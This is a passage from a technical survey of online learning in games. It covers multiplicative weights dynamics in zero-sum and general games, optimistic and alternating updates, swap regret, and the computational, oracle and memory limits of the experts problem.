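The theorem concerns $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and the strategies the players use at any moment can behave quite differently. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when a zero-sum game has an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$ that uses every pure strategy, two players running multiplicative weights move away from it.

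To see why, suppose both players use the same $\eta$. We can measure the distance to equilibrium by $\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x_t) + \mathrm{KL}(y^*\|y_t)$. Because the exponential is convex, one update changes the row player's term by at least $\eta\,(x^{*\top} M y_t - x_t^\top M y_t)$ and the column player's by at least $\eta\,(x_t^\top M y_t - x_t^\top M y^*)$. When we add these bounds, the $x_t^\top M y_t$ terms cancel, leaving $\eta\,(x^{*\top} M y_t - x_t^\top M y^*)$. At an equilibrium that uses every strategy, each player is indifferent between all of them, so both remaining terms equal the value of the game and the sum is zero. The distance therefore never falls, and it rises in every round in which some player's pure strategies do unequally well.

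Matching pennies illustrates how quickly play drifts from equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads and tails with equal probability. If the players start slightly off even odds with $\eta = 0.1$, their pair of probabilities circles the equilibrium about once every 126 rounds, and its distance from equilibrium doubles about every 555 rounds. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes this as spiralling outwards. The average probabilities still stay close to equilibrium because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. With the best learning rate for a known $T$, the distance doubles once over the whole game, whatever $T$ is.

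Cheung (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that with any constant learning rate, the strategies eventually move to the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. In the continuous-time version of the method, which takes infinitely small steps, the strategies keep returning close to where they started.

These results assume that each player sees the losses averaged over the other's mixed strategy. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, let the players draw pure strategies and update on what the other side actually played. The random draws then push the players away even from an exact equilibrium. In two-player games with fixed learning rates, both spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies. In matching pennies, each player is then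 nearly certain to show one particular face at almost any time, and an outsider who knew which one it was could win almost every round. D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024), in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, prove that the strategies cannot settle down in games like this one. They do settle in what the paper calls strong coordination games, where players earn something only if everyone picks the same action.

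### More players, or a game that isn't zero-sum

In other games, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over combinations of pure strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain on average by committing in advance to a fixed strategy while the others follow the distribution. If every player's average regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, and everyone plays their mixed strategy from one round chosen uniformly at random, then a player who deviates to a fixed strategy gains at most $\varepsilon$ on average, because the largest such gain is the player's average regret.

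All the players have to use the same random round. Two drivers at a crossing may learn to take turns, so that each goes half the time. If each drew separately from their own average, both would go at once a quarter of the time. The shared round coordinates them as a traffic light would. In a two-player zero-sum game, the separate averages are enough, by the proof above.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and finding one is much harder. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players when the game isn't zero-sum. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, so it would be very surprising if a simple learning rule always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly.

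This target is easier to reach, but the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large. D'Andrea and colleagues remark that it can include play that is far from rational. Suppose two players each choose A, B, A-plus or B-plus. Each earns 0.9 if the letters match and 0 if they don't, with 0.1 extra for choosing a plus. If they both play A half the time and both play B the other half, each earns 0.9. A player who committed to A-plus or B-plus instead would earn only 0.55, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though A-plus earns 0.1 more than A whatever the other player does.

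Two players using multiplicative weights would not end up at this outcome, although the regret bound alone does not rule it out. A-plus beats A by 0.1 in every round, so with the best learning rate for 10,000 rounds, A's probability falls below 4% of A-plus's within 1,000 rounds.

### Optimistic updates

The bound of order $\sqrt T$ allows for an opponent who changes the losses as abruptly as possible. When every player uses a slow-moving learning rule, the losses change gradually and the last round is a good guide to the next. *Optimistic Hedge* exploits this by counting the most recent loss twice:

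$$p_{t+1}(i) \propto e^{-\eta\,(L_t(i) + \ell_t(i))} .$$

Syrgkanis and co-authors showed in 2015 that, apart from constants, a player's regret under such rules is at most $\ln N/\eta$, plus $\eta$ times the sum of squared changes in its losses, minus $1/\eta$ times the sum of squared changes in its own strategy. A player's losses change only when the other players' strategies do. If $\eta$ is small enough, the negative terms cancel the positive ones when all the players' bounds are added, leaving only the $\ln N/\eta$ terms.

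*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the constants. For two players with 1,000 strategies each and $\eta = 1/\sqrt 8$, the regrets add up to at most about 39, however many rounds are played. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium gap is this sum divided by the number of rounds $T$, so it falls below 0.01 within about 3,900 rounds, compared with 138,000 for the ordinary rule.

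Optimism can also make the current strategies converge. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved this for optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games. In the matching pennies example with $\eta = 0.1$, the optimistic strategies spiral inwards, and their distance from equilibrium halves about every 555 rounds. Farina and colleagues cite a general result that, for any constant learning rate up to ⅛, this distance shrinks geometrically if the equilibrium is unique, at a speed that depends on the game. Without uniqueness, the strategies still converge under a certain learning-rate schedule.

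In games that are not zero-sum, bounding the sum of the regrets isn't enough to guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires every player's regret to be low. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) explains that one player's negative regret can hide another's large positive one in the sum. The table gives the order of each player's regret when all $n$ players, each with at most $N$ strategies, use the same rule. Most of the entries come from a comparison in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026).

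| Year | Algorithm | Order of each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic rules of Syrgkanis and co-authors | $\sqrt n\,\ln N\; T^{1/4}$ |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge, constant rate | $n \ln N\,(\ln T)^4$ |
| 2025 | Cautious optimism | $n\,(\ln N)^2 \ln T$ |
| 2026 | Optimistic Hedge, constant rate | $\sqrt n\, \ln N \ln T$ |
| 2026 | ECHO-OFTRL | $n^{21}(\ln N)^4$ |
| 2026 | HOOD | $n^3 (\ln N)^2$ |
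| 2026 | MORM | $\sqrt n\,\ln N$ |
| 2026 | CAOH | $\sqrt n\,\ln N$ |

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved the 2021 bound, the first to grow more slowly than any power of $T$. Ignoring constants, though, $(\ln T)^4$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$ only beyond about 200 billion rounds. The last four bounds don't depend on $T$. ECHO-OFTRL, the algorithm in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, predicts the next loss from a cascade of moving averages. HOOD, from *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026), predicts it from several past rounds, with older ones discounted. MORM, from *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026), is a variant of regret matching.

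Optimistic Hedge with a constant learning rate also has regret that stays bounded as $T$ grows, but Dagan et al. found games with three or more players in which the bound is exponential in $nN$. Ha and Luo's algorithm, CAOH, avoids this by changing the learning rate. It tracks the player's *soft regret*, which is regret measured against the best mixed strategy after an entropy penalty, and lowers the rate when soft regret is far from zero in either direction. A player who is doing much better than any fixed strategy therefore learns more slowly, which makes the game more predictable for the others, and the player's lead can absorb the resulting loss.

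Using ordinary regret in the same formula would fail. The learner always gives some probability to bad strategies, and their losses raise its regret. Higher regret would lower the rate, so the learner would take longer to shift probability away from the bad strategies. Ha and Luo show that regret can then grow in proportion to $T$.

Their bound is $5120\sqrt n \ln N$, or about 50,000 for two players with 1,000 strategies each. In that case, it becomes smaller than the ordinary bound for Hedge only after about 720 million rounds. In their experiments, the constant-rate rule's regret grew exponentially with the numbers of players and strategies, while CAOH's regret stayed far lower.

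CAOH also keeps its regret to order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ against opponents who don't use it. A later section explains how such rules run on structured strategy sets. All the constant bounds require each player to see its exact expected losses. If players see only the results of random draws, the noise raises regret back to order $\sqrt T$ except in special cases, as the HOOD paper notes.

### Taking turns

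Players can also speed up learning by moving alternately. The row player updates, the column player responds to the new strategy, and so on. Each strategy then meets two versions of the opponent's, one from before the opponent's update and one from after it. The matching measure is *alternating regret*, which charges the learner for each loss twice, once with the strategy it chose beforehand and once with the next strategy, chosen after seeing the loss:

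$$\sum_{t=1}^T \left(p_t\cdot \ell_t + p_{t+1}\cdot \ell_t\right) - 2\min_i \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(i) .$$

*Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, August 2026) settled how small alternating regret can be. With $N$ experts, a corrected version of Hedge keeps it to at most $10 \ln N$ for any number of rounds and any sequence of losses between $-1$ and 1. For 1,000 experts, the bound is about 69. The best earlier bounds grew as $T^{1/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Tao and Zheng independently found the same rate.

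In each round of Zhang's lower bound, the opponent gives a loss of $-1$ to a random half of the surviving experts and a loss of 1 to everyone else. Only the half with loss $-1$ survives. The learner cannot know in advance which half that will be, so its expected loss exceeds the eventual winner's by at least 1 per round. Its second choice, made after seeing the losses, can at best match the winner. Only one expert is left after $\log_2 N$ rounds, so the alternating regret is at least 9 with 1,000 experts.

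The algorithm works because the learner already knows half of what it will pay for. The strategy $p_t$ faces $\ell_{t-1} + \ell_t$, and $\ell_{t-1}$ is in the past. Let $q_{t-1}$ be the exponential weights distribution for the sum of these double losses so far, with $\eta = 1/10$. Let $c_i$ be expert $i$'s latest loss minus the average under $q_{t-1}$, and $H$ the average of $c_i^2$. The learner plays

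$$p_t(i) = q_{t-1}(i)\left[1 - 4\eta\, c_i - 2\eta^2\,(c_i^2 - H)\right].$$

An expert whose latest loss was 0.5 below average gets about 20% more probability than Hedge would give it.

In the ordinary proof, the convexity of the exponential adds at most $\eta/8$ to the regret bound in each round, and these amounts sum to the term in $T$. Zhang subtracts a multiple of the variance of the latest losses from the logarithm of the partition function. The corrected quantity is concave between one round and the next, so its decrease accounts for the learner's entire loss. No error accumulates over the rounds, and only the term $\ln N/\eta$ remains.

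When two players take turns using this rule, their average play is within order $\ln N/T$ of a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games and of a coarse correlated equilibrium in other games. Zhang leaves open the case of more than two players.

Alternation also changes the path of the current strategies. In matching pennies with plain multiplicative weights, the strategies circle the equilibrium on a nearly closed loop when players take turns, instead of spiralling outwards. But Zhang cites a result that alternating fictitious play, which has no regularization, can have regret of order $\sqrt T$ even in matching pennies.

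### When the best strategy changes

The benchmark in all these results is a single fixed strategy, which can be a poor standard. If the opponent in rock, paper, scissors plays rock for 1,000 rounds, then paper for 1,000, then scissors for 1,000, every fixed strategy loses 1,500. Multiplicative weights also loses about 1,500, the same as a player choosing at random. It learns to play paper in the first phase, but paper builds up such a large lead that the learner plays almost nothing else until the game is nearly over.

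*Fixed Share*, a rule due to Herbster and Warmuth, corrects this. After the usual update, the learner takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the experts:

$$w_{t+1}(i) = (1-\alpha)\,v_t(i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_j v_t(j), \qquad v_t(i) = w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)} .$$

No expert's share of the weight ever falls below $\alpha/N$, so one that starts to do well can recover quickly.

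The regret bound follows from the cost of a starting distribution. Treat every schedule of experts, one for each round, as an expert in its own right. Let the starting distribution pick the first expert at random and then, with probability $\alpha$ in each later round, switch to a random one. Exponential weights on these $N^T$ schedules gives the rule above, because the learner can merge the weights of all schedules that currently follow the same expert. It therefore needs only $N$ numbers. With $\alpha = k/T$, the logarithm of one over the starting weight of a schedule with $k$ switches is at most about

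$$(k+1)\ln N + k \ln\frac{T}{k} + k ,$$

and this takes the place of $\ln N$ in the regret bound.

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, allowing ten switches raises the expression from 6.9 to 155 and the bound from 186 to about 880. In the rock, paper, scissors example, a Fixed Share learner tuned for two switches loses at most about 173 instead of 1,500.

### Opponents who react

A learner with low regret can also play poorly against an opponent who reacts, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player loses 0.2 when both cooperate and 0.6 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 1. The opponent plays tit for tat, copying the learner's previous move.

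Defecting loses less than cooperating in every round, whatever the opponent does, so multiplicative weights soon defects almost every time and loses about 0.6 per round. Its regret is low because always defecting is the best fixed strategy against the moves the opponent actually made. But a player who always cooperated would have lost only 0.2 per round. Policy regret, which the first section introduced, counts this difference of 0.4 per round.

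A learner who holds each choice for a block of rounds can find the better policy. Tit for tat adjusts after the first round of a block, and the learner then sees a loss of 0.2 per round for cooperating or 0.6 for defecting. But it sees this loss only for the choice it held, and it makes far fewer decisions than there are rounds, so its policy regret grows faster than ordinary regret would.

### Swap regret

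Ordinary regret asks whether one fixed strategy would have done better throughout. *Swap regret* asks whether the learner could have improved by replacing each strategy, wherever it played it, with another. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) describes the replacement as a *swap function* $f$, which sends each strategy $i$ to some strategy $f(i)$. Swap regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T p_t\cdot\ell_t - \min_f \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(f(i)) .$$

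In the game with A and A-plus, a player would gain 0.1 per round by always playing A-plus instead of A and B-plus instead of B, so the bad outcome described there has high swap regret. *The concentration game* (2026) states the general result that if every player's average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the record of play is a *correlated equilibrium* to within $\varepsilon$. In a correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by deviating, even after learning which strategy the shared draw assigned to it.

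There are $N^N$ swap functions, and a learner can run multiplicative weights with each of them as an expert. It plays the mixed strategy that its current mixture of swap functions leaves unchanged. The logarithm of $N^N$ is $N \ln N$, so the bound on swap regret is $\sqrt{T N \ln N/2}$. Blum and Mansour obtained the same order with only $N$ copies of an ordinary learner, one for each strategy it might want to replace. For 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 5,900, compared with 186 for ordinary regret. Reducing the bound on average swap regret to 0.1 takes about 345,000 rounds.

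Swap regret can be much lower in self-play. Zhang cites a 2026 result by Mai that it stays constant when all players use the same optimistic rule.

In 2023, Dagan and co-authors and, independently, Peng and Rubinstein found learners that need a number of rounds depending on $N$ only through a power of $\ln N$, against any opponent. The learner runs $d$ copies of multiplicative weights at different speeds. With $T = M^d$ rounds, the first copy makes $M$ decisions and holds each one for $T/M$ rounds. The second copy restarts in each of those blocks and makes $M$ decisions within it, holding each for $T/M^2$ rounds, and so on, until the last copy, which decides every round. The learner plays an even mixture of the $d$ recommendations.

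To bound the swap regret, take one copy's recommendation during one of its blocks. The recommendation doesn't change within the block, so even after a swap it is still one fixed mixed strategy, and it can't beat the best pure strategy for that block. The next copy runs multiplicative weights on exactly that block and loses at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2M)}$ more per round than the best pure strategy. Each copy after swapping therefore does at most that much better than the next copy does without swapping. When the learner adds up the copies, the losses of neighbouring copies cancel, and the average swap regret is at most

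$$\frac1d + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2M}} .$$

The number of rounds this bound requires grows very quickly as the target regret shrinks. For an average swap regret of 0.1 with 1,000 strategies, it requires about $10^{49}$ rounds, compared with 345,000 for the older method. At that level of regret, the new method needs fewer rounds only when there are more than about $10^{61}$ strategies. Dagan and co-authors proved that, with any method, the number of rounds must grow either roughly in proportion to $N$ or exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

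## The cost of one weight per strategy, and what no algorithm can avoid

The regret bound grows slowly with the number of pure strategies $N$, which enters only through $\sqrt{\ln N}$. But multiplicative weights also stores $N$ weights and updates each one after every round, so its memory and computation per round grow in proportion to $N$. Squaring the number of strategies doubles the number of rounds the learner needs for a given average regret, but makes the table of weights $N$ times as large.

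### Routes across a grid

Suppose a driver crosses a city from its south-west corner to its north-east corner, always heading north or east, on streets that form a square grid with $n$ blocks along each side. A route covers $2n$ blocks, $n$ of them heading north, so there are $\binom{2n}{n}$ routes, or six when $n = 2$. Let the loss of a route be the average delay on its blocks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

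With $n = 20$ there are about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ routes. The logarithm of that number is only 25.6, so the bound on average regret falls to 0.05 after about 5,100 rounds. At eight bytes each, the weights take up 1.1 terabytes. A processor that updates a billion weights per second needs more than two minutes per round and about eight days for all 5,100 rounds.

With $n = 50$ there are about $10^{29}$ routes. The driver needs about 13,400 rounds, 2.6 times as many as before, but the table of weights is $7 \times 10^{17}$ times as large. It would fill ten million ten-terabyte disks for every person alive, and a machine making $10^{18}$ updates per second would need about 3,200 years to finish a single round.

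The larger grid has 5,100 blocks, so 5,100 delays determine the losses of all $10^{29}$ routes. The next section explains how a learner can use this to run multiplicative weights without listing the routes.

Other strategies made up of many small choices are just as numerous. Gupta, Goemans and Jaillet (2016), in *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases*, study games in which the players choose spanning trees, matchings or paths in a network. The number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

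In a game with several moves, a pure strategy is a plan that fixes a choice at every decision point the player may reach. Suppose a player moves ten times, with two options each time, and sees one of two replies after each move. There is one decision point at the start, two after the first reply, four after the second, and so on up to 512 at the tenth move. That makes 1,023 decision points, so the player has $2^{1023}$ plans.

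| Pure strategies | $N$ | Rounds for average regret 0.05 | Table of weights (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes across a 20-by-20 grid | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 5,100 | 1.1 |
| Choices of 10 items from 100 | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 6,100 | 140 |
| Rankings of 20 items | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 8,500 | $1.9 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Routes across a 50-by-50 grid | $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ | 13,400 | $8 \times 10^{17}$ |
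| Plans for ten two-way moves | $9 \times 10^{307}$ | 142,000 | $7 \times 10^{296}$ |

### Looking up losses one at a time

Suppose one expert's loss gives no information about another's, and the learner can only look up losses one at a time. One good expert, hidden among the $N$, never loses, and all the others lose 1 in every round. A learner that has looked at a quarter of the experts has found the good one with probability at most ¼, so its average regret is at least ¾. Low regret therefore takes time of order $N$. Multiplicative weights takes $N$ steps in each of $\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, so for a fixed target its total time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

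Reducing the computation per round doesn't help, because the learner then needs more rounds. Hazan and Koren describe a version of multiplicative weights that follows one expert per round and examines another, picked uniformly at random. It multiplies the examined expert's loss by $N$ and updates only that expert's weight. Averaged over the random pick, each expert's estimated loss equals its true loss. The learner stores the weights in a binary tree whose nodes hold the sums of the weights below them, so it can draw an expert in about $\log_2 N$ steps, or 37 for the smaller grid.

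However, the estimates can be as large as $N$, which raises the regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 experts, the bound on average regret falls to 0.05 after about 160 million rounds, compared with 1,400 for the ordinary method.

### What a best-response oracle can save

A learner can easily find the single hidden expert if it can ask which expert would have done best so far. A *best-response oracle* answers that kind of question, and fast ones exist for many problems. For example, a route planner finds the quickest route for given delays without listing all the routes.

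Hazan and Koren ask how much time an oracle saves when the learner knows nothing else about the experts. In their model, an expert's loss depends on the action that the opponent takes in that round. The learner can look up the loss of any expert against any action. It can also give the oracle a list of actions with probabilities, and the oracle returns the expert with the lowest average loss against that mixture. Each lookup, each oracle call and each list entry the learner writes down takes one unit of time. They prove that the learner needs total time of order $\sqrt N$ to bring its average regret below a target, and that this is also enough, up to logarithmic factors.

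The lower bound uses a construction with $\sqrt N$ hidden good experts instead of one. The construction numbers the experts, divides them in order into $\sqrt N$ groups of $\sqrt N$, and picks one good expert at random from each group. The opponent's actions are also numbered from 1 to $N$, and in round $t$ the opponent plays the number of the good expert in group $t$. An expert loses 0 if it is good and its number is at least the number played, and otherwise it loses 1. For example, the good expert in group 5 loses nothing in the first five rounds and loses 1 in every later round, while the good expert in the last group never loses.

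After round $t$, the learner can ask for the best reply to everything the opponent has played. The good expert of group $t$ is a correct answer, since it hasn't lost yet. But the opponent has just played that expert's number, so the learner already knows it, and the expert will lose in every later round.

To avoid losses, the learner has to find the good expert of some later group before the opponent reaches that group. It can either look up candidates itself or list them for the oracle, which takes at least as long. The chance of success is proportional to the number of candidates tried. To keep its average regret below ½, the learner must therefore try at least $\sqrt N/4$ candidates on average, or 250,000 when there are a trillion experts.

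The problem is hard because an opponent chooses the losses. If the losses were independent draws from one distribution, an expert that did best on a sample of about $\log N$ rounds would also do well in future rounds, and a single call to the oracle would find it.

### How the square-root algorithm works

Hazan and Koren's algorithm, which achieves order $\sqrt N$, combines two learners. It is based on *leaders*, the experts that have had the smallest total loss at some point in the game. The oracle supplies the current leader after each round.

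1. One draws about $2\sqrt N \ln T$ experts at random before the game and runs multiplicative weights on them, with the cheap rounds described above.
2. The other, called LEADERS, runs multiplicative weights on recent leaders only. If at most $L$ different experts ever lead, its regret is of order $\sqrt{LT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

A third copy of multiplicative weights chooses between the two learners in each round. It adds a little weight to both every time, much as Fixed Share does, so that it can switch quickly.

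To see why this works, we rank the experts by the last round in which each one leads, with the final leader first. The random sample almost certainly includes an expert $x$ from the top $\sqrt N$ in this ranking. Let $T_0$ be the last round in which $x$ leads. No expert has a smaller total loss than $x$ at that point, so the first learner, which has low regret against $x$, has low regret against every expert. After $T_0$, only experts ranked above $x$ can lead, and there are fewer than $\sqrt N$ of them, so LEADERS does well for the rest of the game.

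LEADERS keeps a buffer of recent leaders, because two experts who keep swapping the lead can make follow-the-leader perform badly. When a new leader arrives and the buffer is full, LEADERS removes the expert whose last lead was longest ago. The right buffer size is not known in advance, so LEADERS runs buffers with 2, 4, 8 and more places side by side, each with several learning rates, and uses another copy of multiplicative weights to choose among them.

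The regret bound for the whole algorithm is $40 N^{1/4} \ln(NT)/\sqrt T$ per round. With a trillion strategies, this reaches 0.05 after about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ rounds. Multiplicative weights guarantees the same after about 5,500 rounds and $5.5 \times 10^{15}$ weight updates. The total work is therefore similar, and the algorithm does less work than multiplicative weights only with many more strategies. Even then, it helps only a learner who simulates the rounds on a computer. A driver who makes one trip a day is better off with multiplicative weights, which needs far fewer rounds.

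Two players who use this algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium of an $N$-by-$N$ zero-sum game in time of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. Hazan and Koren show that no method does better, using a game in which each pure strategy is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner has a height, and there is only one peak. Apart from ties, the player who names the higher corner wins. The best reply to a mixture of corners is the highest corner that is in the mixture or next to one of its corners, so the oracle helps a player climb only one step at a time. The value of the game is ¼ or ¾ depending on whether the height of the peak is even or odd. David Aldous proved in 1983 that determining this can require checking the heights of about $\sqrt N$ corners, and Scott Aaronson later sharpened the result.

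### Counting calls instead of time

Another way to measure the cost is to count calls to the oracle and treat all other computation as free. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, do this for a learner who has to label points yes or no. The experts are rules that label every point, possibly infinitely many of them, and the learner has access to the rules only through the oracle. An adaptive opponent can force a regret of at least

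$$\frac{T}{2(Q+1)} - \frac{Q}{2}$$

on any learner that makes at most $Q$ calls. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 450 for ten calls and 228 for twenty. With a hundred calls, the bound no longer guarantees any regret.

In the proof, the points fall into hidden blocks, and each rule answers yes on one block and no everywhere else. The opponent shows points from two blocks that are new to the learner and labels one block yes and the other no, so the learner can only guess. A call to the oracle may reveal the two blocks, but the opponent then moves on to two new ones, so the learner is wrong about half the time. The best rule in hindsight answers yes on the yes-block with the most points, so it is right on at least a share $1/(Q+1)$ of the points labeled yes. A learner who knew the blocks from the start would have regret of order $\sqrt T$.

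A learner that has only the oracle stays at a disadvantage however many calls it makes. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) measures the gap using the *Littlestone dimension* $d$ of the rules, which is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case if it knows the rules and one of them is always right. If one rule is always right, a learner with only the oracle makes order $2^d$ mistakes in the worst case. When no rule is perfect, its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T\,2^d}$, compared with $\sqrt{Td}$ for a learner that knows the rules. Under some conditions, covered in a later section, an oracle is enough for a fast algorithm.

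### Keeping fewer than N numbers

The memory a learner needs is a separate question from its running time. Suppose the learner sees every expert's loss in each round but can store only $S$ numbers from one round to the next. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this case, in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*. They prove that an average regret of $\varepsilon$ requires memory of at least order $N/(\varepsilon^2 T)$, even when each expert's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

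Suppose each of $N$ experts is right with probability $½$, except for one that is right with slightly higher probability $½ + \varepsilon$. It takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to tell that expert from the others. A learner that can follow only $S$ experts at once has to test them in about $N/S$ batches, each lasting that many rounds.

The bound on total regret is $\sqrt{NT/S}$, so regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires memory of order $N$, as much as the full table. To reach average regret $\varepsilon$, memory times rounds must be at least of order $N/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner on the 20-by-20 grid with room for a billion numbers could reach an average regret of 0.05 in about 55,000 rounds, compared with 5,100 with the full table. If the routes on the 50-by-50 grid had unrelated losses, a learner with the same memory would need about $4 \times 10^{22}$ rounds.

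The same quantity $N/\varepsilon^2$ appears when communication is limited. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) studies a setting where each of $s$ servers knows only part of every expert's loss, and a coordinator has to choose an expert. If the servers' losses all lie within a fixed positive range, $(N+s)/\varepsilon^2$ bits of communication are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for an average regret of order $\varepsilon$ relative to the size of the combined losses. With 1,000 experts, 50 servers and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 420,000 bits before the logarithmic factors.

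The learner can need less memory when the best expert rarely loses. The lower bound of Srinivas and colleagues applies only when the best expert loses fairly often. If the best expert never loses, the learner can run the halving algorithm on a pool of $N/T$ random experts, up to logarithmic factors, and draw a new pool when all the experts in the old one have made a mistake. Srinivas and colleagues extend this idea to a best expert that makes up to about $\varepsilon^2 T/\log^2 N$ mistakes, using memory of order $N/(\varepsilon T)$.

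The other result is that keeping up with the best expert takes less memory than identifying it. Suppose that in the first half of a game the experts in some set $X$ lose nothing and the others always lose, and that in the second half the same is true of another set $Y$. To name an expert that belongs to both sets, the learner would have to remember $X$, which takes about $N$ bits. But it can have low regret by following some member of $X$ in the first half and some member of $Y$ in the second, and if the sets are large, a small random sample will contain such experts.

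### The pool-and-evict method

Srinivas and colleagues matched their lower bound only for losses that arrive in random order. Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, gave the first algorithm with both memory below order $N$ and regret below order $T$ on any loss sequence the opponent fixes in advance. The algorithm divides the game into periods of $B$ rounds and keeps a small pool of experts.

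1. At the start of a period, the learner adds a few experts to the pool, chosen at random from all $N$.
2. During the period, it runs multiplicative weights on the pool, starting from equal weights.
3. At the end of the period, it evicts experts from the pool according to a fixed rule.

Choosing which experts to keep is the hard part. Keeping those with the lowest average loss fails when, for example, the best expert does steadily well, while most newcomers do even better in every third period and much worse in the other two. A newcomer that joins just before one of its good periods will evict the best expert, which may not return for a long time because the learner rarely draws any particular expert.

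Peng and Zhang's rule removes an expert from the pool unless its average loss since joining is more than $\varepsilon$ lower than that of every older member over the same period. This keeps the pool to about $1/\varepsilon$ experts. The learner has to record each expert's loss since each newer one arrived, so it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ numbers.

To bound the regret, we consider, for each period, what would happen if the best expert joined the pool at the start of that period. There are two cases.

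- If some older expert would eventually evict it, then that older expert is already in the pool and does almost as well as the best expert until the time of the eviction. The learner therefore does well over that stretch, even though it never drew the best expert.
- If the best expert would stay until the end, the learner may do badly in this period. But each period of this kind gives it a chance to draw the best expert and keep it for good. With $m$ new experts per period, this takes about $N/m$ such periods on average.

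The total regret is at most $\varepsilon T + T/\sqrt B + NB/m$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the eviction rule, the second from restarting multiplicative weights, and the third from periods when the best expert is missing. The argument works only if the opponent fixes the losses in advance, because otherwise the best expert's eviction could depend on which experts the learner picks.

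Peng and Zhang reduce the regret further by running the algorithm on top of itself. With memory of order $\sqrt N$, the regret then grows as $T^{4/5}$. In *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts*, Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2023) lower this to $T^{2/3}$, partly through a simpler rule. The rule removes an expert if an older expert's total loss since its own arrival is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the newer expert's total since the newer one arrived. The totals of the remaining experts therefore shrink by a factor of at least $1+\varepsilon$ from each expert to the next newer one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and totals between 1 and 10,000, at most about 930 experts can remain, and the learner stores one total for each.

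In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, Peng and Rubinstein achieve regret of order $\sqrt{NT/S}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They compare each expert with a benchmark that follows, in each period, whichever member of the pool did best in that period. The algorithm removes any expert that does no better than this benchmark over its time in the pool. The benchmark is so strong that only about $\log_2 T$ experts can remain, or 14 in a game of 10,000 rounds.

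This rule complicates the proof because adding the best expert to the pool could push out other experts, which might save experts that would otherwise have left, and so on, making the overall effect unclear. Peng and Rubinstein therefore judge experts against a small random sample of the pool rather than all of it. Most experts are never in the sample, so they don't affect the others. The algorithm also runs several versions with different period lengths and passes good experts from the short periods to the long ones.

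### Opponents who watch the learner

A learner needs much more memory when its opponent reacts to its choices. Peng and Rubinstein prove that memory of $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, is both necessary and sufficient for regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against such an adaptive opponent. Against an oblivious opponent, memory that is a power of $\log(NT)$ is enough. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) covers this gap alongside other results on low-memory algorithms whose inputs depend on their earlier outputs.

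If the opponent sees the learner's probabilities for the current round before setting the losses, the learner needs memory of order $N$. Peng and Zhang first proved a version of this by counting. A learner with $b$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^b$ states, so in a repeated zero-sum game it has at most $2^b$ mixed strategies to choose from. If the opponent always plays the best reply, a learner with low regret must have at least one strategy that is close to optimal for the game. Peng and Zhang build a very large family of games in which any one mixed strategy is close to optimal for only a few, so $2^b$ must be very large. Peng and Rubinstein strengthened the bound to order $N$ for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$.

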